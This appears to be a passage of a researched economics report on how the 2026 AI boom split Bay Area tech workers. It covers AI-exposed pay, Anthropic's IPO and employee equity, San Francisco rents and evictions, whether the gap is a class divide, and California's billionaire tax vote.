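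Indeed's data on advertised pay seem to show a much broader boom. Between 2021 and 2026, advertised pay rose 46% in the occupations most exposed to AI, 25% in the least exposed and 39% overall, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026). The most exposed occupations include software development, data analysis, marketing and banking.

Much of the difference comes from which jobs employers advertise. *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026) reports that in the most exposed occupations, the entry-level share of advertisements with a salary fell from 29% to 10%, while the senior share rose from 22% to 47%. It is an account of the same study by Four-Leaf, a company that sells interview coaching. The next table combines those shares with invented, fixed salaries.

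| Level | Salary in both years | Share of advertisements, 2021 | Share of advertisements, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $80,000 | 29% | 10% |
| Middle | $120,000 | 49% | 43% |
| Senior | $180,000 | 22% | 47% |
| **Average advertised salary** | | **$121,600** | **$144,200** |

Average pay rises by 19% although no job pays more. The least exposed occupations also shifted toward senior jobs, but only about a third as much.

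Indeed's economists used three separate adjustments to estimate how much faster pay had grown in AI-exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release. The extra growth was 5.7% after they allowed for changes in the mix of occupations, 4.7% when they compared the same job titles over time, and 2.4% when they held the mix of seniority constant. The 2.4% figure could easily be due to chance. It may also be too low, because AI could be one reason employers now prefer senior staff, in which case holding seniority constant removes part of AI's effect on pay.

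None of these figures measures the value of AI skills. Indeed grouped the advertisements by occupation, so one for an ordinary programmer counts as highly exposed to AI even if it never mentions AI. Tech Times UK nevertheless presents the 46% as a premium for AI skills. A comparison of engineers with similar experience who do and don't build AI systems would be better evidence. Orosz found that AI engineers earn more than other software engineers, but companies may be giving AI work to people who would have been well paid anyway.

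Advertised salaries also differ from what people accept. Across all occupations, advertised salaries rose 2.4% in the year to June 2026, less than the 3.5% rise in consumer prices. A laid-off engineer who learns to build AI applications may well earn more than one who doesn't, but might still not match their old salary and shares.

### Fewer computing students

Students have noticed the change in the job market, and undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science programs fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment records from colleges. The drop will do little to reduce competition for people looking for work now, because most students who chose another subject this autumn would not have graduated until about 2030.

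By then the students' choice may look wise or badly timed. If AI keeps taking over beginners' tasks, they will have avoided a crowded field. If companies start hiring beginners again, there may be too few graduates to hire. Companies may later run short of experienced engineers too, because almost all senior engineers in 2035 will need to have had a first job well before then.

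## June to November 2026: stock market listings make AI employees rich

Two stock market listings made thousands of tech workers rich, at least on paper. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has also invested heavily in AI, went public first, in June 2026. Its listing turned roughly 4,400 people into millionaires, according to Quartz. Many of them work near its headquarters in Hawthorne, in Los Angeles County, so the Bay Area probably gained less from that listing than from the next one.

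San Francisco-based Anthropic announced its draft filing on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on November 19. It had planned to sell them at $70 to $78 each. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, and the banks set the price at $83, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. The offering raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's record of $75 billion, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026).

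OpenAI's employees are still waiting for a listing, so their large stock awards remain shares in a private company. OpenAI announced its filing a week after Anthropic, according to Bowers (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI are going public*. In September, Sam Altman said the listing would slip to 2027 and called the present an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, linked the delay to worries about safety. By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. It had first hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected, and it was by then seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First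 Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### What Anthropic's employees held

Anthropic's filing with the US stock market regulator lists about 1.8 billion employee options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron. At the $83 offer price, the options were worth $144 billion (an average of $80.09 each) and the other awards $91 billion, for a total of about $235 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the mean was around $44 million per employee. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) gives almost the same result, $232 billion in total and $44 million each.

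The next table repeats the calculation at later prices. The last price comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

| Date | Share price | Value of options and awards | Mean per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $235 billion | $44 million |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $318 billion | $60 million |
| Close, November 19 | $97.17 | $277 billion | $52 million |
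| Close, November 24 | $81.91 | $232 billion | $44 million |
| Close, December 4 | $91.88 | $261 billion | $49 million |

Each $1 increase in the share price adds $2.9 billion to the total, or about $550,000 per employee. On November 24 the price hit an intraday low of $75.61, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026).

The mean is a poor estimate of what a typical employee has. Former Anthropic staff hold some of the options and awards, so dividing the total by the number of current staff gives too high a figure. If former staff held a tenth of the total, the mean for current staff would be $40 million. Some awards have also not vested, so employees could still lose them. But the calculation probably leaves out shares that employees had already bought by exercising their options.

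Early employees hold far more than recent ones. CNBC estimated that about 5,100 employees became millionaires on paper and that at least 400 of them had more than $100 million (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires*). Hill.com, a platform that tracks trading in private companies' shares, estimated that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million. A New York Times essay also gave the 600 figure.

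If Hill.com is right, the median employee, number 2,650 of 5,300, has only slightly more than $10 million, since about 2,800 employees have more than that amount. The median is therefore less than a quarter of the mean.

These figures are estimates from models, because the filing's totals don't show how Anthropic divided the awards among its staff. The estimated number of people above $100 million could also vary considerably with the share price. Someone whose shares were worth $86 million at the offer price had just over $100 million at the first day's close. In June, Hill.com had expected about 800 people at SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI combined to pass $100 million. Anthropic was then valued at $965 billion, and its valuation rose by more than half before the listing.

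Most of this wealth existed before the listing. In June, private investors already valued Anthropic at nearly two-thirds of the $1.5 trillion at which it went public. The listing set a public price for the shares and made them much easier to sell.

### Why published valuations differ

Reports of Anthropic's first day of trading differ on the company's value. Cameron put it at $1.27 trillion, Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) at just over $1.3 trillion, and the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) at nearly $1.8 trillion.

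Most of the difference comes from which shares each report counted. Anthropic has issued about 13.4 billion shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A valuation can also include shares the company will have to issue when employees use their options, their share awards vest, or lenders exchange certain loans for stock. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the $83 offer price implies about 18 billion shares in all.

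| Share price | Issued shares only | All shares, including options and awards |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| $88.30 | $1.18 trillion | $1.60 trillion |
| $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.02 trillion |

Mixing the two methods can make a small fall look like a crash. Cameron wrote that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion and then "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close". That implies a fall of more than a third, but the share price fell only 13% between the first trade and the close. Similarly, *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offering and $1.175 trillion the next day, although the shares closed that day at $88.30, above the offer price.

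The larger share count gives a better measure of an employee's stake, because each new share reduces everyone else's percentage. A stake of 0.001% of all 18 billion shares is worth about $15 million at the offer price.

### How much the date of hire matters

Smith's article includes Andrew Benson's estimate of what employees hired in each year would have if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion. Benson's total for the staff was $331 billion, so the last column shows his figures multiplied by 0.71 to match the $235 billion total at the offer price.

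| Hired | People | Each, at $2 trillion | Each, at the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2023 | 300 to 500 | $110 million to $400 million | $78 million to $285 million |
| 2024 | 440 to 640 | $200 million to $300 million | $142 million to $213 million |
| 2025 | About 1,360 | $70 million to $95 million | $50 million to $68 million |
| 2026 | About 3,000 | $10 million to $20 million | $7 million to $14 million |

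More than half of the staff joined in 2026, but by these figures they hold only 9% to 18% of the total. The amounts are probably too high for every group, because Benson divided all the options and awards among current employees. In the estimate, about 940 of them joined by the end of 2024, when Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026). That leaves very little room for people who have since left.

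Early employees have more because an award of the same dollar value contained many more shares when the price was low. The next table compares two invented employees whose shares vest monthly over four years. The second was much more sought after and got an offer worth ten times as much.

| | Hired November 2023 | Hired May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the award when hired | $1 million | $10 million |
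| Share price when hired | $0.50 | $60 |
| Number of shares | 2,000,000 | 166,667 |
| Value at $83 | $166 million | $13.8 million |
| Part vested by November 2026 | $124.5 million | $1.7 million |

The person who joined in 2023 has 12 times as much in total as the person who joined in 2026, and about 72 times as much in vested shares. They are also much safer if the share price falls. At $40, the 2023 award would still be worth $80 million, while the 2026 award would be worth $6.7 million, a third less than the company promised.

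People who joined Anthropic in 2023 took a bigger risk, because the company could easily have failed. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still asking job candidates in 2026 what they would do if the stock fell to zero.

### When employees can sell

After an IPO, a lock-up agreement usually stops insiders from selling for several months. Anthropic's looser agreement let current and former employees, consultants and some others sell up to 10% of their locked-up shares, or 315 million shares in all, on the first day of trading. Employees can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026, and the rest in stages over the following year. The founders must wait about 180 days before they can sell 29% of their remaining shares.

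Nobody outside the company knows how many employees sold on the first day, because ordinary staff don't have to report their trades. Selling 10,000 shares at the opening price would have brought an employee $1.1 million, compared with about $819,000 at the close three trading days later.

The employees could not all have sold at these prices. They held 2.9 billion options and awards, and investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, a record-breaking debut. MarketWatch warned that the price could drift lower as more shares become available. About 1.7 billion shares will come out of lock-up soon after the 2026 results, more than the 1.13 billion sold in the offering. Many other holders will therefore be free to sell when employees get their next big chance.

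Critics also doubt that Anthropic is worth so much. It was valued at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the past year, and made an operating loss of $567 million in its latest quarter. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford University told Newsweek that the company now had to grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything". The share price had recovered to $91.88 by December 4, but employees elsewhere have already lost money by keeping their shares. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in the AI chip company Cerebras had fallen sharply within six months of its IPO.

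### Taxes

All the figures so far are before tax, which can take about half. In the United States, RSUs are taxed as ordinary pay when the employee receives the shares. A Californian with a very high income pays top rates of 37% in federal income tax, 13.3% in state income tax and 2.35% for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. Together these take almost 53% of each additional dollar, so $10 million of shares leaves a little under $5 million.

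With most options, employees owe the same taxes on their gain when they use the option to buy shares. Some options qualify for a lower federal rate if the employee keeps the shares long enough, which brings the combined rate down to about 37%. On a gain of $80.09 per share, the employee then keeps roughly $12 more after tax.

But waiting for the lower rate is risky. Suppose someone exercises ordinary options when the shares are at $83 and keeps all the shares. They owe about $42 a share in tax, even if the price later falls to $40. They could then owe more in tax than the shares are worth, as happened to some tech workers after the dot-com crash of 2000. Selling some shares immediately to pay the tax avoids most of this risk.

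San Francisco gets none of the income tax, because California law doesn't let cities tax income. A proposal for a local "IPO tax" failed in 2019, according to Bowers.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders could sell some of their shares before anyone else. Each sold about 3.4 million shares to the banks at $83, for roughly $280 million, and kept about 237 million, worth $19.7 billion at that price. Dario Amodei sold about 1.4% of his stake.

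Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, the gifts would total about $110 billion and leave each founder with nearly $4 billion. Their value will depend on the share price when the founders make them, and at $40 a share they would be worth about $53 billion. In January, Amodei had warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people leading the AI boom should be willing to give up both wealth and power. The pledge is a serious response to the part of that argument about wealth, but it doesn't cover the employees' $235 billion. Some employees are considering donations worth millions, while many are prioritizing family homes and help for relatives, according to *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026).

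### How much of this is pay for AI skill?

If about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are millionaires on paper, then recruiters, lawyers and office staff must be among them. Their pay is far higher than that of people doing the same jobs at companies whose shares haven't risen as much. Kira Martins managed digital assets at Snap before losing the job in 2026. Someone who took a similar job at Anthropic in 2024 would very probably be a millionaire now, even without knowing how to train an AI model.

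Suppose Anthropic had also hired a recruiter in November 2023 and promised $150,000 of shares at the invented price of $0.50. The recruiter would have 300,000 shares, worth $24.9 million at the offer price. That is $11 million more than the shares of the researcher hired in 2026 would be worth, even though the researcher's award was 67 times as large when granted.

The average option in the filing was worth $80.09 at the offer price. A company normally sets an option's fixed price at the value of a share on the day it grants the option, so all of that $80.09 came from growth after that day. The employer decided how many options to grant each person for their skills, but later growth raised the value of everyone's options, including the recruiter's.

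Skill still explains part of the wealth. Anthropic probably gave top researchers more shares than office staff who joined at the same time, and the company could not have grown as it did without people who knew how to build its models. Early employees may also have been unusually good at judging which AI company would succeed. But there are no published figures for shares by job, so the size of any difference is unknown.

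Offers like the one Meta made to Matt Deitke are a better measure of what employers will pay for AI skill, because the company knew roughly how much it was promising and chose the person individually. Anthropic's 400 to 600 employees with more than $100 million far outnumber the people known to have had such offers. So most of the very rich employees in AI probably became rich by joining the right company early, whatever their job, rather than because employers bid for them.

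### Google in 2004 and Facebook in 2012

Silicon Valley has had similar but much smaller listings before. Google went public in August 2004 at $85 a share, and Facebook in May 2012 at $38. The table shows each company's value at its offer price and how many employees it had shortly before listing.

| Company | Valuation | Employees | Valuation per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2004) | $23 billion | About 2,300 | $10 million |
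| Facebook (2012) | $104 billion | About 3,500 | $30 million |
| Anthropic (2026) | $1.5 trillion | About 5,300 | $283 million |

The last column overstates what employees received, since founders and investors owned much of each company. Even if Google's staff had owned the entire company, they would have averaged less than a quarter of the $44 million mean at Anthropic. Google's valuation leaves out unused options, but these are far too small to close that gap. Inflation doesn't explain it either, since consumer prices have less than doubled since 2004. Smith points out that the first few employees of a very successful company have often made hundreds of millions of dollars, but that it is new for several hundred people at one company to do so.

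Anthropic is also in San Francisco, while Google and Facebook were farther south. The largest earlier listing by a San Francisco company was Uber's in 2019, which valued it at $82.4 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's valuation before its shares went on sale.

The two older listings turned out very differently for employees who kept their shares. Google's shares more than doubled within six months. Facebook's fell from an offer price of $38 to below $18 by September 2012, and were worth little more than half the offer price when most employees could first sell that autumn. Those who had to sell then to buy a house or pay taxes got much less than they had expected in May. The shares did not return to $38 until the summer of 2013, and people who could afford to wait eventually made many times that amount.

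## 2026: rents, home prices and whether the split is a class divide

San Francisco's rents were rising fast months before Anthropic's shares began trading. The city's median rent rose 25.6% in the year to September 2026, and no other major US city had faster increases that year, according to *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package With Immediate Actions*, from the San Francisco Mayor's Office. In June, only 2.2% of the city's multifamily housing was vacant and available to rent, compared with 4.1% in San Jose and 3.4% in New York.

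Home prices also rose, though the size of the increase depends on the month and the measure. Tech Brew's *The new tech elite is here* puts the median sale price in May at $1.7 million, up 16% from a year earlier and almost four times the national median. By the end of August, the brokerage Compass was reporting a 25% rise, according to Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026). In June, 44 homes sold for at least $1 million over the asking price. The seller of one $3 million apartment was willing to accept OpenAI or Anthropic shares as payment, according to AFP's *AI gold rush upends San Francisco housing market* (2026).

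Part of the rise in rents is a recovery from the pandemic, when people left San Francisco. A one-bedroom apartment cost $3,415 a month in August 2025, just below the old peak of $3,500, according to Axios' *AI hiring spree pushes San Francisco rents to pre-pandemic levels* (2025). By April 2026 it cost about $4,000, 14% above the old peak. Consumer prices had risen by more than a quarter since early 2020, so after inflation the apartment was still cheaper than before the pandemic. It could still take a larger share of income for tenants whose pay hadn't kept up with prices, and rents continued to climb after April.

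### Tech workers on six-figure salaries

In June 2026 The New York Times described a couple who couldn't find a one-bedroom apartment in San Francisco for under $5,000 a month. Katrine Razniak, a recruiter, earned $180,000 a year and Adam Woodbury, a software engineer, earned $185,000 (The Decoder, *San Francisco's AI boom is pricing out six-figure tech workers*). They looked at about 30 apartments in three months, but other people outbid them or the rent was too high (Maxwell, 2026, *The ‘AI Elite’ Are Making Even Six-Figure-Earning SF Tech Workers Feel Priced*). Woodbury moved to the Lake Tahoe area, feeling "not good enough to live here anymore" without a job at an AI company. Razniak stayed in a shared apartment for $1,650 a month.

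The couple's limit of $5,000 a month was 16% of their joint income before tax. A common guideline allows 30%, which would be about $9,100. The lower limit was sensible because layoffs were so frequent and job searches so long that they needed a rent one salary could cover. If Woodbury had lost his job, $5,000 a month would have taken a third of Razniak's salary, while $9,100 would have taken 61%.

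Alan Wang, a software engineer at Meta who earns nearly $200,000, shares a $4,600 apartment in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco. He told Fortune that if he paid $4,000 a month to live alone, he couldn't save for retirement or pay off debts (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded*). He is competing for housing with highly paid people in their twenties who can easily afford $10,000 a month. Some applicants have offered landlords a year's rent in advance.

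When homes are scarce, a household's chance of getting one depends more on how its income ranks against others' than on the income itself. Suppose 150 households want 100 apartments and landlords choose those who can pay most. A couple with the 80th-highest income gets an apartment. If 30 richer households then arrive, the couple drops to 110th place and doesn't get one, although their pay hasn't changed. AI wealth can therefore make other well-paid people in San Francisco worse off without affecting someone with the same salary in another city.

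Buying a home is even harder than renting one. In the southern part of the region, 28% of millennials own homes, compared with 68% of baby boomers, according to KQED. Mark Wogulis, a biochemist in his sixties who lost his job at a biotech company, sold his house in Berkeley and bought one in Santa Fe, New Mexico, without a mortgage. He did not want to leave, but owning a home made early retirement possible.

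### AI money and scarce building

Economists who have commented on the rise blame both AI money and a shortage of homes, but they don't say how many of the 25.6 percentage points each explains. Kara Ng, an economist at the property site Zillow, told Axios that the city was roughly 140,000 homes short after decades of building too little. In 2024 the city authorized fewer new homes than in any year since 2010. Ted Egan, San Francisco's chief economist, emphasizes the scale of the new money. Mission Local (2026) reported his remarks at an event, where he said that companies in the city received 60% of US venture capital investment in AI over three years, and close to $190 billion in the last of those years.

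Dividing the effect precisely between the causes may not be possible, because each cause increases the other's effect. In the invented example below, AI money raises demand for apartments in two cities by 10% at the old rents. In both cities, every 10% rise in rent makes renters want 5% less housing. One city can't build more homes, while in the other, every 10% rise in rent brings 15% more homes.

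| Rise in rents | City that can't build | City that builds easily |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI money | 0% | 0% |
| With AI money | 20% | 5% |

In the city that can't build, rents rise by 20%, the increase needed to reduce demand by 10%. Without AI money they wouldn't have risen at all, so AI money accounts for all 20 points. With easy building they would have risen by only five points, so scarcity accounts for 15 of the 20. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The example fits a rise over several years, because even a city that builds easily can't add many homes in a single year.

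AI money explains the timing of the 2026 jump better than the housing shortage does. The shortage is decades old and did not stop rents from falling during the pandemic. Limited building also affects the whole Bay Area, yet a June forecast had rents rising by only up to 7% over the next year in Santa Clara and San Benito counties, which include most of Silicon Valley proper (The Real Deal, *Silicon Valley rents to rise as much as 7%*, 2026). That is far below the 2026 jump, though a forecast is not perfectly comparable with an actual rise. *AI is quietly splitting the housing market in two* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Bay Area luxury home prices had risen 13% by May while prices of affordable homes were falling. A general shortage would be expected to push up both.

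AI pay was one of several sources of housing demand. Companies were also ordering staff back to the office, and a strong stock market had made buyers of expensive homes richer across the country.

The employees' shares could add much more. Before Anthropic's listing, the property company Redfin estimated that current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic could have $198 billion after tax, equal to nearly a third of the value of all housing in the San Francisco metropolitan area, as Hong reported. They won't spend it all on houses, and many can't sell their shares yet. But few homes are for sale at any time, so a few thousand rich buyers can raise prices a lot.

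Some tenant groups and academics dispute the emphasis on scarcity and blame unequal pay, the city's dependence on tech and the treatment of housing as an investment, according to La Vie Zine's *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101* (2026), a reprint of Madison Alvarado's article for the San Francisco Public Press. They want more affordable housing and stronger tenant protections rather than more market-rate apartments. Pro-housing groups reply that developers won't build until rents are high enough to cover their costs. "We need the rent to go back up," Corey Smith of the Housing Action Coalition said at a city hearing in 2025, according to Mission Local. If Smith is right, high rents will eventually lead developers to build more homes, but not soon enough for people who have to move this year.

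### The rent emergency

On September 10, 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a "rent emergency" and proposed six ordinances and more than $30 million of spending. One ordinance would stop landlords from evicting tenants who owe less than one month's rent, as set by the federal government's market rate. Another would cap yearly increases at 10% for rent-controlled tenants whose landlords saved up earlier increases to charge all at once. The package would also pay for lawyers for 400 more households facing eviction.

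These measures protect people who already have an apartment. They would not help Razniak and Woodbury find one, since landlords can set any price for a vacant unit. Mission Local (2026) reported that Meg Heisler of the Anti-Displacement Coalition called the package "incomplete" even for existing tenants, many of whom leave before a case reaches court because landlords press them to accept a payment to move out.

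Counts of evictions differ widely. The mayor's office counted just over 1,000 notices by September, about a quarter of them for unpaid rent. The Eviction Defense Collaborative, which represents tenants, counted more than 2,400 evictions that landlords had begun since January (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Mayor Declares Rent Emergency, Announces Several Tenant Protection Proposals*). Its litigation director said over 70% were for unpaid rent. Landlords generally don't have to file notices for unpaid rent with the city, which probably explains the gap. Excluding unpaid-rent cases, the two counts are close, at roughly 750 and 720.

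People outside tech have the most trouble with these rents. Rent of $4,000 a month takes 27% of a $180,000 pre-tax salary but 80% of a $60,000 one. Someone earning $60,000 in a rent-controlled apartment may pay far less, but can't afford to leave it. David Blosser of the rental agency RentSFNow told NPR that teachers, service workers and nonprofit employees become "financially trapped in place". They can't easily move when they find a better job, have a baby or get divorced.

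### Three meanings of class

Whether tech's split is a class divide depends on what "class" means. It can refer to a person's yearly income or to their wealth, which is what they own minus what they owe. It can also refer to how easily they could lose their livelihood and how much say they have over their own work and other people's.

The table applies these meanings to four invented people. The lab employee has a salary of $300,000 and 100,000 unvested stock options at a fixed price of $83. The support worker used to earn $60,000.

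| Person | Income | Wealth | Security and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid-off engineer with $1 million in vested shares | Up to $450 a week in benefits | $1 million | No job, but can wait years for one |
| Employed engineer who rents | $180,000 a year | Some savings | Depends on one employer |
| New lab employee | $300,000 a year | Almost none yet | Would lose salary and options together |
| Laid-off support worker | Up to $450 a week in benefits | None | Can't pay next month's rent |

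Income is a misleading way to compare the laid-off engineer with the support worker. It puts both at the bottom, because California's maximum unemployment benefit is the same for both. The engineer's $1 million in shares would cover $8,000 a month in spending for more than ten years, or about five if the shares lost half their value. The support worker's benefits come to about $1,950 a month, less than half the rent on a typical one-bedroom apartment.

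Wealth correctly separates the laid-off engineer from the support worker, but it puts the employed engineer much closer to the support worker. Despite a high income, the employed engineer has little prospect of buying a typical home in the city. A single person in California earning $180,000 takes home about $120,000 after tax. Rent takes $48,000 and everything else $36,000, which leaves $36,000 a year to save. Saving a 20% deposit for a $1.7 million home would take more than nine years. A mortgage for the rest at 6% interest would then cost about $8,150 a month, more than 80% of the engineer's take-home pay.

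The new lab employee is the hardest to place. At the share price of $91.88 on December 4, the options would be worth $888,000 if they had all vested, but a dismissal or a fall in the share price could still wipe that out. So this person has a high income and good prospects but is not yet wealthy.

None of the four has much control over their work. A company can dismiss an engineer as easily as a support worker, and $1 million of shares is less than 0.0001% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. If class means control, founders and executives are in one class and everyone they employ, including most AI researchers, is in another. An outstanding researcher with several job offers has more bargaining power than the others, but only as long as the labs want that person's skills.

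Only the support worker ranks low on all three measures, and nobody ranks high on all three. It is therefore hard to judge a person's class from their AI skills or a layoff without knowing what they own.

### Why some people call it a class divide

Wealth on this scale can replace work. The median Anthropic employee probably has a little over $10 million in shares and options, or about $5 million after tax. By a common rule of thumb, savings last about 30 years if people spend 4% in the first year and the same amount, adjusted for inflation, each year after that. On $5 million, that is $200,000 a year, more than the employed engineer earns. The employee could also leave much of the money to their children. A high salary alone provides neither advantage, which is the best reason to call the split a class divide rather than a difference in pay.

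Getting these jobs also depends partly on whom people know. Frontier labs hire many of their researchers from one another, and companies swamped by applications rely on referrals. Some friends with whom Smith, the economics writer, shared potluck dinners three years ago now give parties in San Francisco mansions with ocean views. A group whose members work together, recommend each other for jobs and live in the same expensive neighborhoods could become closed to outsiders. But referrals and expensive neighborhoods were part of tech before the AI boom, and no one has yet measured whether the networks have become more closed.

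The most pessimistic version is the idea of a "permanent underclass", which Angelo reports as fearful talk accompanying the AI boom. The prediction is that AI will eventually do most work more cheaply than people. Wages would then fall, and people could no longer become wealthy by saving from a salary. Income would go mainly to the owners of AI companies, land or other assets, and anyone without assets by then could never catch up. The employed engineer would end up in the same class as the support worker, which helps explain why the idea frightens people on good salaries.

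The argument is logically sound, but its first step hasn't happened. Overall employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown since 2022, though it has fallen for young workers. The word "permanent" is also right only if governments don't tax the owners and share out the money, or give everyone a stake in the companies. That is more a political prediction than an economic one, and it could easily be wrong.

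### Why the term is misleading

People still move into the richest group. More than half of Anthropic's staff joined in 2026, most of them presumably from other employers, and an engineer on an ordinary tech salary can reach a lab in one job change. People can also fall out of the group if their company dismisses them before their shares vest or if the share price collapses. A class usually lasts for generations, and most of these fortunes are less than three years old. However, the labs have only a few thousand openings, too few to give most tech workers a realistic chance, and recent recruits have received far less than early ones.

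Most tech workers are also well off by national standards. A $180,000 salary alone would put a household in roughly the top fifth by income, according to Tech Brew, and most American workers have never earned $100,000. Calling Razniak and Woodbury the lower class of the AI boom would make the term nearly useless for describing a cleaner or a cook in the same city, who pays San Francisco rents without tech pay, severance or shares. If the Bay Area has a class divide, cleaners and cooks are on the lower side of it, and most stories about the tech split leave them out.

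Whether the rich employees are a class depends on whether their advantage lasts, not on whether they got it through luck. Many owe their wealth largely to when they joined, but that is a weaker objection to calling them a class, because people born into rich families were lucky too.

For now, "wealth divide" is more accurate than "class divide". It describes the gap between people who received early shares in a few companies and everyone else, including employed engineers, without implying that the gap is already permanent. "Class divide" would be accurate if, in 20 years, the children of early AI employees held most of the best jobs and homes.

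### If only AI people grow rich

People in AI are far from the only ones getting rich today. By Smith's figures, Anthropic has between 0.5% and 1.3% of all Americans with more than $100 million, so nearly all of them made their money elsewhere. Smith asked what tensions would arise among the country's elites if only people in AI got rich from now on. He also cites a comparison in which Anthropic's founders and employees own as much as the poorest third of Americans combined. The comparison is striking partly because many people in that third have debts that cancel out what they own.

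If it did become true, other professionals might object first, because they compete for the same homes and schools. Doctors, lawyers and engineers outside AI also have more political influence than poorer tenants. Other fields could lose good people as well. Alex Brenner, who works in healthcare like his fiancée, told NPR that they liked their jobs and didn't want to "jump ship just to afford rent". If enough nurses and teachers changed careers or left the city, even residents with no interest in the tech industry would notice.

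### California's vote on taxing billionaires

In November 2026, California voted on whether to tax part of this wealth. Proposition 40 would have charged billionaires a one-time tax of 5% on most of what they owned, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). The health workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion for healthcare and education. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, after billionaires spent $378 million against it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed it, and other opponents argued that a one-time tax wouldn't solve the state's budget problems.

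Nearly everyone in the tech split would have owed nothing under the tax. Each of Anthropic's seven founders kept shares worth $19.7 billion at the offer price. If the tax had applied to them at that price, 5% would have been about $985 million each, or $6.9 billion in all. An employee with $400 million would have paid nothing. Even if the tax had passed, a couple like Razniak and Woodbury would still have been bidding against thousands of millionaires who didn't owe it.

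Voters did approve a tax on high incomes at the same election, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026). Income taxes reach far more AI employees, but they don't apply to increases in the value of unsold shares, so founders can hold billions for years without paying income tax on the gain. A wealth tax is meant to cover those holdings. The union has said it will try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find another way to pay for healthcare. It will have to get around Proposition 42, a billionaire-backed countermeasure that passed at the same election and was designed to ban wealth taxes, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026).
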